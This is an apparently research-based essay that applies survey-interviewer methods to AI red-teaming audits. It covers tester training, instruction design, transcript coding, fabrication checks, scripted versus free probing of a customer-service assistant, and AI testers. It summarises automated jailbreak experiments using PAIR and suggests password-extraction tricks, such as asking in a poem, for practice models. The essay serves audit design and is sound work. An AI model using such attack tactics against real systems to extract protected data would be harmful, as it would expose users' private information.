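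This research does not establish whether training reduces the intra-interviewer correlation (ρ), which is its main gap for an audit that estimates a failure rate. Daikeler lists this among the questions that remain largely unanswered. Training can improve everyone's work without making people more alike. Suppose half of a team succeeds in 5 percent of attempts and the other half in 15 percent, which gives a ρ of about 0.028. A course that doubles everyone's success rate, to 10 and 30 percent, would raise ρ to 0.063. At 50 attempts per tester, the design effect would rise from 2.4 to 4.1. The team would find more failures, but each attempt would provide less independent information about the overall rate.

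### How instructions changed automated attacks

Rewriting an instruction takes much less time than training testers. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified thirteen dimensions along which red-teaming instructions vary. Four concern the text: how specifically it names a risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the testers' expertise, the system under attack, permitted and forbidden actions, the division of roles, the evaluation method, the reporting format, limits on time or queries, whether people work at the same time, and incentives.

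Instructions for people usually begin with the aim of the exercise, may suggest topics or tactics, and often list forbidden actions. Instructions for AI agents tend to begin by assigning a role, such as "expert red-teaming assistant", and to specify the output format. Instructions range from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Two teams testing the same system for the same harm could therefore receive almost entirely different instructions.

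The researchers measured the consequences in an experiment with an AI attacker. They took the instructions from five real exercises designed for people, run by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific added instructions for making the poison ricin.

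The researchers combined five templates, three harms and three levels of detail to make 45 instruction sets. The attacker, a small model called GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each set. The first versions rarely worked, so the researchers refined them step by step with PAIR, a published method. They sent the refined prompts to five openly available models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable data. A different model scored every reply on a ten-point scale, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

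| Feature of the instruction | Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the risk | Broad | 18.3% |
| | Intermediate | 16.1% |
| | Specific | 17.3% |
| Length | Short | 18.0% |
| | Medium | 14.9% |
| | Long | 19.2% |
| Examples | With | 21.7% |
| | Without | 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With | 15.1% |
| | Without | 18.7% |

Describing the risk more specifically in the instruction had different effects depending on the type of risk, which the averages obscure. Greater detail lowered the success rate for autonomy, from 19.2 to 15.3 percent, and for physical harm, from 14.6 to 12.5 percent. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7 to 16.0 percent at the intermediate level and then rose to 22.7 percent. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9 percent of the time, compared with 5.3 percent for instructions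 that named ricin. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a closely guarded danger triggers refusals that a vaguer request avoids. If so, an auditor who asks only about the most notorious dangers may conclude that a model is safer than it is.

These comparisons are experimental because the researchers chose the harm and level of detail for each instruction and left the rest of the text largely unchanged. The results for examples, definitions and length are observational, since the researchers recorded these features after generating the instructions and did not vary them independently.

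Other differences between templates are most likely to confound the results for examples and definitions, because each template either had them in all its versions or in none. The pooled success rates imply that two of the five templates contained examples and two contained definitions. The 7-point difference for examples therefore comes from comparing two templates with three others, which also differed in tone, structure and advice. Running thousands of attacks per template does not separate these effects. A better experiment would include examples in only half the copies of each template.

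Feffer and colleagues also compared the influence of the instructions with that of the model under attack. In their regression, a one-standard-deviation difference between target models multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, compared with 1.24 for kinds of harm and 1.16 for templates. Those differences would raise a success rate of 17 percent to about 21, 20 and 19 percent, respectively. The template figure understates how much the choice of template mattered, because it excludes the effects that the regression attributed to examples and definitions.

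The kind of harm an exercise focuses on clearly matters, but the experiment can't show that it matters nearly as much as the model, as the researchers conclude it does. A variance estimated from only three kinds of harm is uncertain by about 100 percent, and one estimated from five models by about 70 percent, so the difference between the two estimates, 1.31 and 1.24, could easily be due to chance. All the measured factors together also explained only about a tenth of the variation in whether attacks succeeded.

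Repeating the experiment with a leading proprietary model produced the same main patterns, though success rates were higher when that model wrote the attacks and lower when it was the target. The patterns are therefore less likely to be specific to one small attacker. But the repeat used the same five templates, so it did not separate the effect of examples from the effects of a template's other features.

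No people took part in these attacks, and human testers may react differently, particularly to definitions of harm. The attacker was a model with some safeguards, and it refused to write attacks when the researchers switched on its reasoning. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger refusals. If the refusals came from the attacker, a definition would have made it less likely to write attacks, which should not happen with a person who has agreed to red-team.

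Definitions can still suit an audit despite a lower success rate, because organisers who want a consistent failure rate need everyone to look for the same thing. Examples may show an inexperienced tester what works, but they may also lead the whole team to copy the same few attacks. *Organization Matters* cites research in which prompt templates improved the performance of non-experts, so there is a trade-off between helping beginners and keeping their ideas varied.

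Feffer and colleagues argue that a success rate can't be interpreted without knowing the instructions behind it. At the very least, organisers should keep the instructions fixed when they compare results across models or years. If publishing the full text would help attackers, organisers can describe the instructions along the thirteen dimensions instead. An audit also can't rule out harms that its participants weren't instructed to look for.

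### Coding what interviewers do

Instructions and training are useful only if people follow them, which survey supervisors check in several ways. In behaviour coding, for example, a coder listens to an interview and marks, for each question, whether the interviewer read the text correctly, probed without leading and recorded the answer properly. Supervisors can then give the interviewer specific examples of what went wrong.

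Wuyts and Loosveldt tested whether breaking interviewing rules predicts how much an interviewer contributes to interviewer variance. They used two rounds of the European Social Survey in Belgium, with 88 and 80 Dutch-speaking interviewers. About half of each group worked in both rounds. For most interviewers, coders assessed a single recording, usually an early one. Those who broke more rules in that recording tended to contribute more to interviewer variance across the survey.

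Interviewers who sped up over the course of an interview also tended to contribute more variance, regardless of how they did in the recording. Both effects were modest, so a supervisor could use them to decide whose work to examine first, but not whom to dismiss. In the nine telephone surveys from Michigan, Groves and Magilavy had found no such link between mistakes and unusual results, possibly because those interviewers were well trained and closely supervised.

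Coding a red-team conversation is easier in one respect than coding an interview, because the transcript already exists. Coders could record whether a tester pursued the assigned harm, revealed that it was a test, suggested the answer, followed up after a refusal and recognised a success. They would need different codes from the ones used for interviewers, since changing the wording is part of a red-teamer's job. Coding two or three early conversations per tester would let supervisors correct misunderstandings before they affect hundreds of attempts.

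### Recordings as a deterrent

Supervisors often use recordings to catch bad interviewing, but recordings may also prevent it if interviewers know they are being recorded. Olbrich and colleagues studied this in a German panel survey on employment and social security, which began audio-recording face-to-face interviews in its tenth year. Respondents had to consent, so interviewers always knew whether they were being recorded.

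People who agree to a recording may differ from those who refuse. To account for this, the researchers followed respondents who had the same interviewer for four years, including three before the recordings began. They compared the change in interview length for people who consented in the tenth year with the change for people who did not. Recording added about 15 seconds, or 30 percent, to a two-question section on social participation and about 3 seconds, or 16 percent, to a single question on life satisfaction.

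The clearest evidence comes from respondents whose recording status changed. A section counted as suspiciously fast if the interviewer got through it at more than four words per second. Among respondents who were recorded one year but not the next, the share of suspiciously fast interviews on social participation rose from under 2 percent to 31 percent. Among those who changed the other way, it fell from 24 percent to under 3 percent. These were largely the same respondents answering familiar questions, so the interviewers' behaviour is the most likely explanation.

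Recording did not detectably change the average answers to these questions, perhaps because respondents already knew the questions or because the introductory text that interviewers had skipped made little difference. But interviewer variance was larger in unrecorded interviews. More careful interviewing can thus make interviewers' results more alike even when the average stays the same.

Differences between interviewers also accounted for roughly a third of the variation in respondents' consent to recording in the telephone and face-to-face interviews. Some interviewers may have discouraged consent so that they could work unobserved. An audit avoids this problem if the organisers provide the interface and save every conversation automatically.

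But saving conversations may not deter anyone by itself. The German interviewers knew that their employer would use the recordings to evaluate them. Organisers should similarly tell testers in advance that a supervisor will read a random sample of their transcripts, and give them prompt feedback on those transcripts. Nobody appears to have measured whether this makes testers more careful.

### Detecting fabricated work

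The most serious form of misconduct is falsification, a deliberate and unreported departure from the instructions that could contaminate the data. An interviewer might invent all or part of an interview, question the wrong person, or enter a false "no" to avoid follow-up questions.

Nobody knows how common interviewer fabrication is. In most of the studies of confirmed cases that Olbrich reviews, between 1 and 10 percent of the data were at least partly fabricated, although a few studies found less than 1 percent and others more than 30. These studies describe surveys in which someone looked for fraud, found it and published the result, so they can't provide an overall rate. Fabricated interviews barely affected the findings in some datasets, but in others a small proportion was enough to change them.

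Supervisors can contact respondents again to confirm that an interview took place, but checking everyone is expensive. Statistical methods help them choose which interviews to check by flagging those that were too quick, sets of answers that are nearly identical, and interviewers whose respondents rarely give answers that lead to follow-up questions. Olbrich also looked at how an interviewer's results change during a survey, since some interviewers fabricate from the start, some become lazier and others begin fabricating suddenly. In a German survey of refugees, a multilevel model of these patterns identified an interviewer already known to have falsified data and two suspicious ones whom earlier checks had missed.

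Each of these warning signs has a possible counterpart in audit transcripts, though the comparison below is by analogy:

| Warning sign in a survey | Possible counterpart in an audit | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews go faster than anyone could read aloud | Long prompts arrive faster than anyone could type | The tester drafted them elsewhere |
| Sets of answers are nearly identical | Attempts share almost all their wording | The tester is refining one attack |
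| Few answers lead to further questions | Most conversations stop at the first refusal | The tester recognises a dead end |
| An interviewer's results change suddenly | A tester's style or success rate changes suddenly | The tester discovered a new tactic |
| Respondents don't remember the interview | A successful prompt fails when someone resends it | The model's replies vary at random |

Comparing the wording of attempts would have revealed the fill-in-the-blank templates in Anthropic's 2022 data. A simple program can remove the words that change, group the prompts that are then nearly identical, and report how many distinct attacks each tester made. Whether reuse is misconduct depends on the instructions. It is sensible for a bounty hunter to reuse a successful attack, but a tester who does so when asked to explore new ideas is not doing the job. In either case, supervisors should keep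 the attempts and label each with its group, so that analysts can count them individually or by group.

Resending a prompt is the easiest check, but a failure to reproduce the result proves little. A prompt that works 10 percent of the time has about a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. A log on the organiser's server is better evidence, since supervisors can use it to check whether the model gave the reply the tester reported. Logs are less helpful for detecting a tester who secretly has another AI system write the attacks. Sudden changes in style or typing speed may raise suspicion, but supervisors should ask for an explanation before drawing conclusions.

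Alcser and colleagues note that paying per interview gives interviewers a reason to hurry or even invent interviews, whereas hourly pay suits work in which some cases take much longer than others. Red-teaming is work of that kind. In one experiment, however, paying per interview made telephone interviewers more productive. Organisations that pay this way sometimes limit the number of interviews per day or pay a bonus for work with few errors. An audit could similarly pay by the hour and add a bonus for well-documented conversations, regardless of their results.

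### A training sequence for testers

Current rules cover model testing in much more detail than the training of testers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. The accompanying voluntary 2025 code of practice calls for outside evaluators to have relevant expertise and experience in evaluating models, but it does not set out a training course for them.

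Testers may also be inexperienced. More than half of the practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and the researchers describe testers who had to deal with differing ideas of harm without enough guidance.

Large surveys offer a more developed example. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues compared three international programmes whose specifications for participating countries run to 65, 199 and 542 pages. One, the OECD's survey of adult skills, provides fully scripted training sessions. Another, a survey of older Europeans called SHARE, trains the national trainers together first. Both methods would suit an audit that uses several contractors, since otherwise each contractor may teach a different idea of what counts as a failure.

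The following four-step sequence is a proposal that combines survey practice with what is known about red-teaming. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

Training would begin with testers reading the same written description of each failure, including borderline cases. They would then individually grade the same 20 transcripts and discuss the cases on which they disagreed. The organisers would rewrite any unclear rule before the audit began. If testers reasonably disagree about what is harmful, the organisers should record the disagreement rather than pressure everyone into the same answer. Half a day would probably be enough for a single type of harm.

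Next, testers would practise on a model with known flaws, much as survey interviewers practise with a scripted respondent. The organisers could instruct a model to keep a password secret but reveal it under certain conditions, such as when a user asks for it in a poem or claims to have forgotten it. Because the trainers know the flaws, they can tell whether a tester missed one, found one without noticing, or gave up too early. If testers choose which attempts to submit, practice in noticing successes could also raise the measured success rate. Feedback should teach method rather than one favourite trick.

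Testers would then take a qualifying test on a model with different flaws. For interviewers, Alcser and colleagues suggest written tests, observed practice interviews or a scripted interview with a supervisor. They also advise survey managers to recruit 10 to 15 percent more people than they need, partly because some will prove unsuitable. Testers should be judged mainly on whether they follow the assignment, document their work and recognise failures.

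A short test of attacking skill would be unreliable. If testers had to find at least three of five flaws to pass, someone with a 60 percent chance of finding each flaw would fail 32 percent of the time, and someone with a 40 percent chance would pass 32 percent of the time. With 21 flaws and a pass mark of 11, each kind of mistake would still happen 17 percent of the time. Selecting the best attackers also makes more sense for an audit that aims to discover failures than for one that estimates how often ordinary users encounter them.

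Finally, testers would recalibrate every few weeks. Kosyakova, Olbrich and colleagues note in *Positive Learning or Deviant Interviewing?* that interviewers' behaviour changes as they gain experience, both during a survey and over their careers. Experienced testers may need recalibration as much as beginners, because habits from earlier projects can be hard to break. Each session could include a few transcripts that everyone has graded before, mixed with new ones, and a short exercise on a practice model. The model's flaws would have to vary between sessions, since testers will remember the old ones. If a tester's grades have drifted, the supervisor can discuss the difference with them and flag the affected work.

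Recalibration should not make all testers attack in the same way. Organisers can require common definitions and record-keeping but let testers choose their own tactics, and they can delay any sharing of successful attacks until the main data collection is over.

An organiser could test the training sequence with little extra effort by randomly assigning half of a new team to complete it and giving the other half only written instructions. Both groups would then attack the same models. Comparing their average success rates would show whether the training made testers more effective. Comparing the variation within each group would begin to show whether the training made testers more alike, though with only 20 or 30 testers per group, this second comparison would detect only a large difference.

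## Standardized or conversational questioning

Survey organisations train and monitor interviewers largely so that every respondent hears the same question. Some researchers argue that consistent meaning matters more than consistent wording, and that interviewers should be free to explain a question because people can understand the same words differently. Experiments since the 1990s have compared the two approaches. Organisers of model audits face a similar choice when they decide whether to give testers a script.

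### The same words or the same meaning

*Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) describes a telephone experiment in which an interviewer asked an American respondent a seemingly easy question, "How many people live in your home?" The respondent said five, then mentioned a sister who was at college but came home for the summer. The interviewer was not allowed to explain the question, so they asked how many people the respondent would say lived there, and recorded five. In a second interview, a different interviewer explained that people away at school don't count, and the respondent changed the answer to four.

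Defenders of standardized interviewing worry that interviewers will explain the same question differently. One might mention the rule about students, another might forget it, and a third might get it wrong, so the recorded household size would depend on who called. If interviewers only repeat the question, the answer reflects the respondent's own reading of it, whoever asks. Survey designers can find common misreadings by testing the question beforehand and then change the wording for everyone.

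Suchman and Jordan (1990), in *Interactional troubles in face-to-face survey interviews*, object that a standardized interview relies on ordinary conversation while suppressing crucial parts of it, such as checking that both people mean the same thing. Another respondent with a sister at college might silently leave her out and answer four. Respondents from two identical households would then give different answers to the same question, even though both interviewers had followed their instructions. On this view, interviewers should let the wording vary so that the meaning stays constant.

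In the form of conversational interviewing that researchers have tested, interviewers first read the question exactly as written. They can then say whatever helps the respondent understand it as the designers intended, but should not push the respondent towards an answer.

Supporters of standardized interviewing judge success by low interviewer variance, while supporters of conversational interviewing judge it by whether answers fit the survey's definitions. A survey can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because respondents who all misunderstand a question in the same way produce no interviewer variance.

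### Accuracy when the answer is known

*Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error* (Schober and Conrad, 1997) compared the two methods in a laboratory. Professional telephone interviewers asked questions from large US government surveys, and respondents answered on behalf of fictional people, using floor plans, job descriptions and purchase receipts that the interviewers could not see. Because the researchers had written these scenarios to fit the surveys' official definitions, they knew every correct answer.

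Half the cases were straightforward and half were complicated. For a question about buying household furniture, a receipt for an end table was straightforward, but one for a floor lamp was complicated because the official definition of furniture excludes lamps.

In *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, Conrad and Schober report that accuracy was almost perfect with either method in straightforward cases. In complicated cases, respondents were right 28 percent of the time in standardized interviews and 87 percent in conversational ones. The original abstract describes this as an increase of "almost 60 percent", but it is 59 percentage points, so accuracy more than tripled. Conversational interviewing also lengthened the median interview from 3.4 to 11.5 minutes.

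Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, added three techniques between standardized and conversational interviewing. Some interviewers could explain a question only when the respondent asked, and others could volunteer an explanation but had to read the official definition aloud. These interviews took between 7.4 and 7.8 minutes, and their accuracy was between that of the two extremes. Across all five techniques, each extra minute was associated with a gain in accuracy of about 7 percentage points in complicated cases.

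The gain seems to come from what interviewers explained rather than from the extra talking. In 46 complicated cases, interviewers gave only parts of a definition that were irrelevant to the scenario. Respondents answered 33 percent of these correctly, compared with 27 percent when they received no explanation.

How much this matters to a real survey depends on how often people's circumstances are complicated. In the laboratory, half the cases were complicated, and overall accuracy rose by about 30 points. If only one case in twenty were complicated, the same improvement on those cases would raise overall accuracy by just 3 points.

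Schober and colleagues also asked 11 interviewers from the same organisation to work as they normally did. Their accuracy in complicated cases was 36 percent. They departed from strict standardization on about a fifth of the questions, usually by asking a follow-up that revealed part of the definition. When they did so in complicated cases, accuracy was 79 percent, which implies that it was about 20 percent when they kept to the rules.

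Interviewers varied greatly in how often they departed from the rules. One never did, while three did so on at least four of the 12 questions in each interview. Those who departed more often also got more accurate answers in complicated cases (a correlation of 0.76, though from only 11 interviewers). A survey with standardized rules can therefore have interviewer variance because some interviewers explain the questions despite the rules and others don't. This is probably not unusual. *Quantitative conversations* (Bell, Fahmy and Gordon, 2014) found extensive unscripted talk in the supposedly standardized interviews of a British survey on poverty.

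### People answering about their own lives

Conrad and Schober tested by telephone whether the benefit would hold outside the laboratory. Interviewers called 227 people twice, about a week apart, and asked the same ten questions about housing and purchases. The first interview was always standardized, and the researchers randomly chose who would have a conversational one the second time.

| | Second interview standardized | Second interview conversational |
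|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed from the first interview | 11.0% | 21.8% |
| Reported purchases that fitted the official definition | 57% | 95% |
| Median length | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |

The researchers had no records of what people had bought, and a changed answer is not necessarily more accurate, so they asked everyone who reported a purchase to list the items. In the first interview, only 57 percent of the items fitted the definitions, so the rise to 95 percent is good evidence that conversation corrected misunderstandings, though not all of them. When people in conversational interviews withdrew a "yes", about a fifth of the purchases behind it had been valid. People who wrongly said "no" both times never listed anything, so the check missed them.

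In the transcribed interviews, respondents asked for help on only 4 percent of questions, although the conversational interviewers had urged them to ask whenever they had the slightest doubt. The interviewers still intervened on 143 of 165 questions, and in three-quarters of those cases the answer stayed the same. Much of the added time was therefore unnecessary, but the interviewers could not tell in advance which explanations would change an answer.

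Better question wording could have replaced some of the explanations. On the question about moving expenses, 130 of 139 misunderstandings were about whether to count do-it-yourself moves or people's own travel costs. A few more words could have prevented most of them. But on the furniture question, respondents misunderstood 23 of the definition's 26 parts, and no question of reasonable length could cover them all.

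### Whether conversation raises interviewer variance

The main worry about conversational interviewing is that it increases interviewer variance, and the field experiment could not settle this because only five interviewers used the method. According to *Collaborative Research*, the summary of a project designed to measure that variance, government agencies have held back from using the method partly because of this worry and partly because the interviews take longer.

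The German experiment that separated recruitment from measurement also compared standardized and conversational interviewing. In each of 15 areas, two interviewers used each method, and each of the 60 interviewers received 120 randomly assigned cases. *Can conversational interviewing improve survey response quality without increasing interviewer effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) reports that conversational interviewing improved the quality of answers without substantially or frequently raising the intra-interviewer correlation, ρ. It significantly increased variance between interviewers on 5 of 55 measures, including weekly working hours, number of close friends and interview length. Chance alone would produce two or three significant differences in 55 tests.

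This is reassuring, but the experiment could easily have missed moderate increases. With 30 interviewers per method and about 30 interviews each, a test on a single question would usually fail to detect a doubling of ρ from 0.02 to 0.04. The stronger finding is that the gain in accuracy more than offset the increase in variance where there was one.

West (2019), in *Designing Studies for Comparing Interviewer Variance Components in Two Groups*, is more cautious about one question, which asked about the longest period of employment in the past 20 years. Errors in the answers differed substantially between conversational interviewers, and West suggests that these interviewers may have applied the method unevenly and needed retraining. Mittereder, Durow and colleagues (2018), in *Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing*, studied 111 recordings from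 the experiment. Conversational interviewers seemed to explain questions even when respondents showed no confusion, and used neutral probes more often than expected.

### Whether the benefit depends on the interviewer

The conversational method would add to interviewer variance if only gifted interviewers could use it well. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, tested this in a regular American telephone survey about the economy. At the end of a standardized interview, interviewers repeated ten questions to 490 respondents, using the conversational method with a randomly chosen half. Answers changed 18.3 percent of the time in the conversational repeats, which took 3.4 minutes, and 13.1 percent of the time in the standardized ones, which took 2.4 minutes.

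Sixteen interviewers also took a test of how well they could judge a situation from a speaker's tone of voice. High scorers gave a definition before the respondent had a chance to speak on 1 percent of questions, compared with 16 percent for low scorers, and they finished the conversational questions half a minute sooner. Almost the same share of answers changed in both groups (18.4 and 17.9 percent).

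This evidence does not support as strong a claim of independence as the title makes. The reported p-value implies that the rate for high scorers could plausibly have been anywhere from 15 to 22 percent, and the real uncertainty is greater because the comparison did not account for clustering by interviewer. Still, the result suggests that ordinary professionals can use the method after two hours of training, and that high scorers waste less of the respondent's time.

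Half the repeated questions asked for opinions, and conversational questioning changed those answers too. Most of that effect came from definitions of the response options. For example, interviewers could explain that "extremely risky" meant that driving while drowsy would cause an accident every time. Someone who hears this may choose a milder option without understanding the question any better, although the pattern remained when the researchers left this question out. Because opinion questions have no true answer, a changed response is weak evidence of improvement. Auditors have the same difficulty when they ask a model to rate its own situation from 1 to 7, because defining a 7 may change the rating without making it more accurate.

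### Weighing accuracy, variance and time

Statisticians combine bias and variance in the mean squared error. For a survey average, it equals:

bias² + (V / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The second part of the mean squared error is the variance from the earlier formula for clustered answers. Suppose 40 percent of people would truly answer "yes" to a question. With standardized interviews, misunderstandings push the expected result to 45 percent. Conversational interviews reduce it to 41 percent but raise ρ from 0.01 to 0.03. In the same total interviewing time, 60 interviewers can complete 1,800 standardized interviews or 1,000 conversational ones, which take 80 percent longer. The square root of the mean squared error gives the typical size of the total error.

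| | Standardized | Conversational |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Bias | 5 points | 1 point |
| Standard error | 1.3 points | 1.9 points |
| Typical total error | 5.2 points | 2.1 points |

Conversational questioning performs much better in this invented case, despite a higher ρ and a smaller sample. It would perform worse if standardized questions had a bias of less than about 1.7 points, so an organisation that already knows its questions are clear is right to stay with the cheaper, standardized method.

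Standardized interviews are also better for measuring change. If people misunderstand the question in the same way every year, the 5-point bias cancels when an analyst subtracts one year's result from another's, and only the smaller standard error remains. This matters for audits, which often compare the safety of a new model with that of the last one.

### What counts as a misunderstanding in an audit

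Survey designers decide what a question means, so a respondent who reads it differently introduces an error. An auditor, however, may want to measure how a model interprets and handles ambiguous requests, because ordinary users write them. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to "clear out the old project files" and it deletes a folder that the user still needs. A tester who first explained which folder to delete would have prevented the failure that the audit was supposed to find.

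Explaining a question makes more sense in a test of what a model can do, because a model that misreads an unusual abbreviation in a chemistry problem may fail even though it could solve the problem. It also makes sense in an interview about a model's preferences, where an answer to the wrong question is useless. Instructions to testers should therefore state whether misreadings count as results or as errors.

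Testers can't rely on a model to reveal that it has misunderstood a request, because it may confidently answer the wrong question, as people often did in the survey experiments. As a quick check, testers can ask the model what it took the request to mean, after the scored part of the conversation. Its explanation may not reflect what produced the original reply, so testers should treat it only as a clue.

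Interviewers can also lead respondents when they explain a question. In one of Schober and colleagues' transcripts, a respondent described a relative who did some gardening on the side. While trying to establish whether this counted as a business, the interviewer suggested that it technically did not. A model that tends to agree with users would be especially likely to accept such a suggestion.

### One audit question under three protocols

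Suppose an online shop wants to know whether its customer-service assistant will give a customer's home address to someone else. The auditor creates fictional customers with invented addresses, so anyone can check whether the assistant has actually disclosed one.

With a fixed script, the auditor writes 40 messages, such as "Where is order 4417 being delivered?", and sends each one 25 times. Because every model receives the same messages, differences between models are easy to interpret. However, the assistant may give the address because it assumes the sender is the customer. If the audit is about strangers, the message should make clear that the sender is a stranger, just as a few extra words would have repaired the question about moving expenses. The assistant may also ask whether the order belongs to the sender. The script contains no reply, so the attempt counts as a pass, although a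 real impostor would say yes.

A fixed script removes most differences between testers, but the 1,000 attempts still aren't independent, because results cluster by message. If the correlation between attempts with the same message were 0.3, the design effect would be 8.2 and the effective sample size about 122. The success rate also applies only to the kinds of request in the script.

When the goal is fixed but the wording is free, each tester receives the same target, details about the fictional customer, definition of success and limit of ten messages. One tester might pose as a courier and another as the customer's spouse. Because they can respond to what the assistant says, they will probably find failures that the script misses. But next year's testers may be more skilled at impersonation, and the success rate would then rise even if the assistant had not changed.

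The third protocol begins with a script and ends with free probing. The software sends a scripted message and, if the assistant asks who is writing, a scripted reply. It saves the result before the tester takes over for up to eight more messages. The script has to come first, because anything the tester improvised would affect the assistant's later replies. Graders score the two parts separately.

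These invented results show why the separate scores are useful:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 400 | 400 |
| Address disclosed during the script | 40 (10%) | 8 (2%) |
| Address first disclosed during free probing | 90 | 118 |
| Address disclosed by the end | 130 (32.5%) | 126 (31.5%) |

The new model looks five times safer in the scripted part, but there is almost no difference between the models after free probing. Perhaps its developer trained it to refuse requests like those in the script. The auditor needed both results to learn that the new model had become much better at refusing simple requests but still had a weakness that the script missed.

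The auditor should be careful when comparing the models by the share of surviving conversations that free probing broke, because the two groups of survivors are not comparable. The new model's group includes easily broken scenarios in which the old model had already failed. The resulting shares, 30 percent for the new model (118 of 392) and 25 percent for the old one (90 of 360), make the new model look weaker. The auditor can instead compare the share of all conversations in which each model had disclosed by the end.

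The fixed script is the best choice for estimating how a failure rate changes between models. Free wording suits the search for new failures, and it can also support an estimate if there are many testers and they represent a defined group of attackers. The combined protocol serves both purposes, but it makes conversations longer, and the scripted opening may steer testers' ideas. An auditor who mainly wants to find new failures should leave some conversations entirely unscripted.

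The survey experiments support the combined protocol more than the free one. Conversational interviewers also start with fixed wording and improvise afterwards. Hubbard and colleagues' interviewers switched methods mid-call and used the wrong one in only 4 of 466 recorded interviews. None of these experiments let interviewers write their own questions, so they provide no direct evidence about testers who do.

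### Comparing protocols without a true answer

The laboratory result of 87 percent is persuasive because the researchers knew the right answers. In the address audit, auditors can use the invented addresses to tell whether a disclosure is real, but they don't know the rate at which impostors succeed, because that depends on who the impostors are and how hard they try. If free wording produces more disclosures than a script, that shows disclosures are possible, but not that the higher rate is more accurate. In audits of manipulation or prejudice, auditors don't even have a record against which to check a single result.

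Conrad and Schober's check on purchases suggests a partial remedy. A grader who doesn't know which protocol produced a transcript could check whether each claimed failure fits the written definition. If 95 percent of the failures from the script fit it but only 60 percent of those from free conversations do, part of free conversation's apparent advantage comes from counting failures that don't meet the definition. The check cannot detect failures that nobody found, just as Conrad and Schober's could not detect purchases that people forgot to mention.

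Researchers could also repeat the 1997 design with a model. They would plant weaknesses in it, half of which a plain request would reveal and half of which would appear only after suitable follow-up. They could then randomly assign testers to the three protocols and count how many weaknesses each group found and how many nonexistent ones it reported. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the experiment would be better at ranking the protocols than at predicting their success rates on real models.

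### AI systems as interviewers

Conversational interviewing has been expensive because people have to do it. An AI interviewer costs much less, and it also seems to remove interviewer variance, since one program can conduct every interview.

Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, tested chatbots in a web survey of 1,800 Americans. They randomly assigned people to a survey without follow-ups, a chatbot that classified their answers and asked them to confirm the category, or a chatbot that asked for more detail or a more relevant answer. Asking for elaboration produced more detailed and informative answers but made respondents' experience slightly worse. The chatbot could ask only one follow-up per question, so the conversation was limited.

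The chatbot ran on a model from the GPT-3 family, which is now very old, so its classification errors are a poor guide to current systems. Respondents also accepted 92 to 96 percent of the categories the chatbot proposed, depending on the question, while independent human coders agreed with only 61 to 91 percent in a sample of answers. Many people apparently said yes because it was easier than correcting the chatbot. If an AI tester asks a model to confirm the tester's interpretation of a reply, the model could agree just as easily, so graders should judge the reply itself.

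AI interviewers can also work by voice. *AI Telephone Surveying* describes a 2025 test with 123 questions, including branches and randomised question order. In *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) conclude that AI interviewers already do more than older automated telephone systems, but report transcription errors and follow-ups of uneven quality. Three of that paper's four authors work for VKL Research, a private company.

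An AI tester adapts its follow-up questions to each reply, so the same program may have quite different conversations with two models. If the auditor needs identical prompts, a fixed script is still necessary.

The program asking the questions can also change if a company updates a hosted model between two audits. A different result could then be due to the new questioner. *Can AI interview?* (2026), which compares AI-led with human-led chat interviews, uses a small model (7 billion parameters) that the researchers run on their own equipment. Auditors who keep a copy of such a model, with its instructions and settings, can use the same questioner next year. But a model that small may be a weak attacker, so even an audit with stable results may not test the audited model very hard.

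Using one AI tester for every attempt hides the variance between testers without removing it, even if that tester is perfectly stable. If the auditor wants to generalise to other testers, the effective sample size still cannot exceed the limit given earlier, the number of testers divided by ρ. With one AI tester and a ρ of 0.02, that limit is 50, even after a million attempts. As with human testers, the limit matters less for a comparison between two models.

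Auditors can instead create several AI testers with different underlying models and instructions. Instructions alone can make a difference, as Anthropic found when it told its AI interviewers to lead the conversation in opposite directions. With 20 versions and the same ρ, the limit would rise from 50 to 1,000. That figure holds only if the versions differ as much as independently chosen testers would, which is unlikely when they all run on the same model.

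## Assigning and rotating testers

Organisers decide which tester attacks which model, in what order, and how long each person stays on the team. A poor assignment can make a model look safe because weak testers attacked it, and statistical analysis can only partly correct the mistake. Survey researchers face the same problem when they divide households among interviewers.

### Why assignment should be random

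Each survey interviewer usually works in one area, so differences between areas can look like differences between interviewers. Statisticians call this confounding.

In 1946, the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis described a solution now called interpenetrated assignment. Each interviewer receives a random part of the whole sample, regardless of location, so the interviewers' sets of households differ only by chance. If their results differ by much more than chance would explain, the interviewers are causing the difference, either by how they ask questions or by whom they persuade to take part.

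Because of the cost, survey organisations typically reserve the method for research, according to Alcser and colleagues. Statisticians have therefore developed partial versions. Biemer and Stokes (1984), in *An Improved Procedure for Estimating the Components of Response Variance*, extended a method that needs random assignment in only some of a survey's areas and allows a single interviewer in each of the others. *Interviewer effects on non-response propensity in longitudinal surveys* relied instead on overlap, with some interviewers working in several areas and some areas having several interviewers. Without any overlap, researchers cannot fully separate the effects of interviewers from those of places. This was a problem in the surveys behind *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting*, where each cluster of households had one interviewer.

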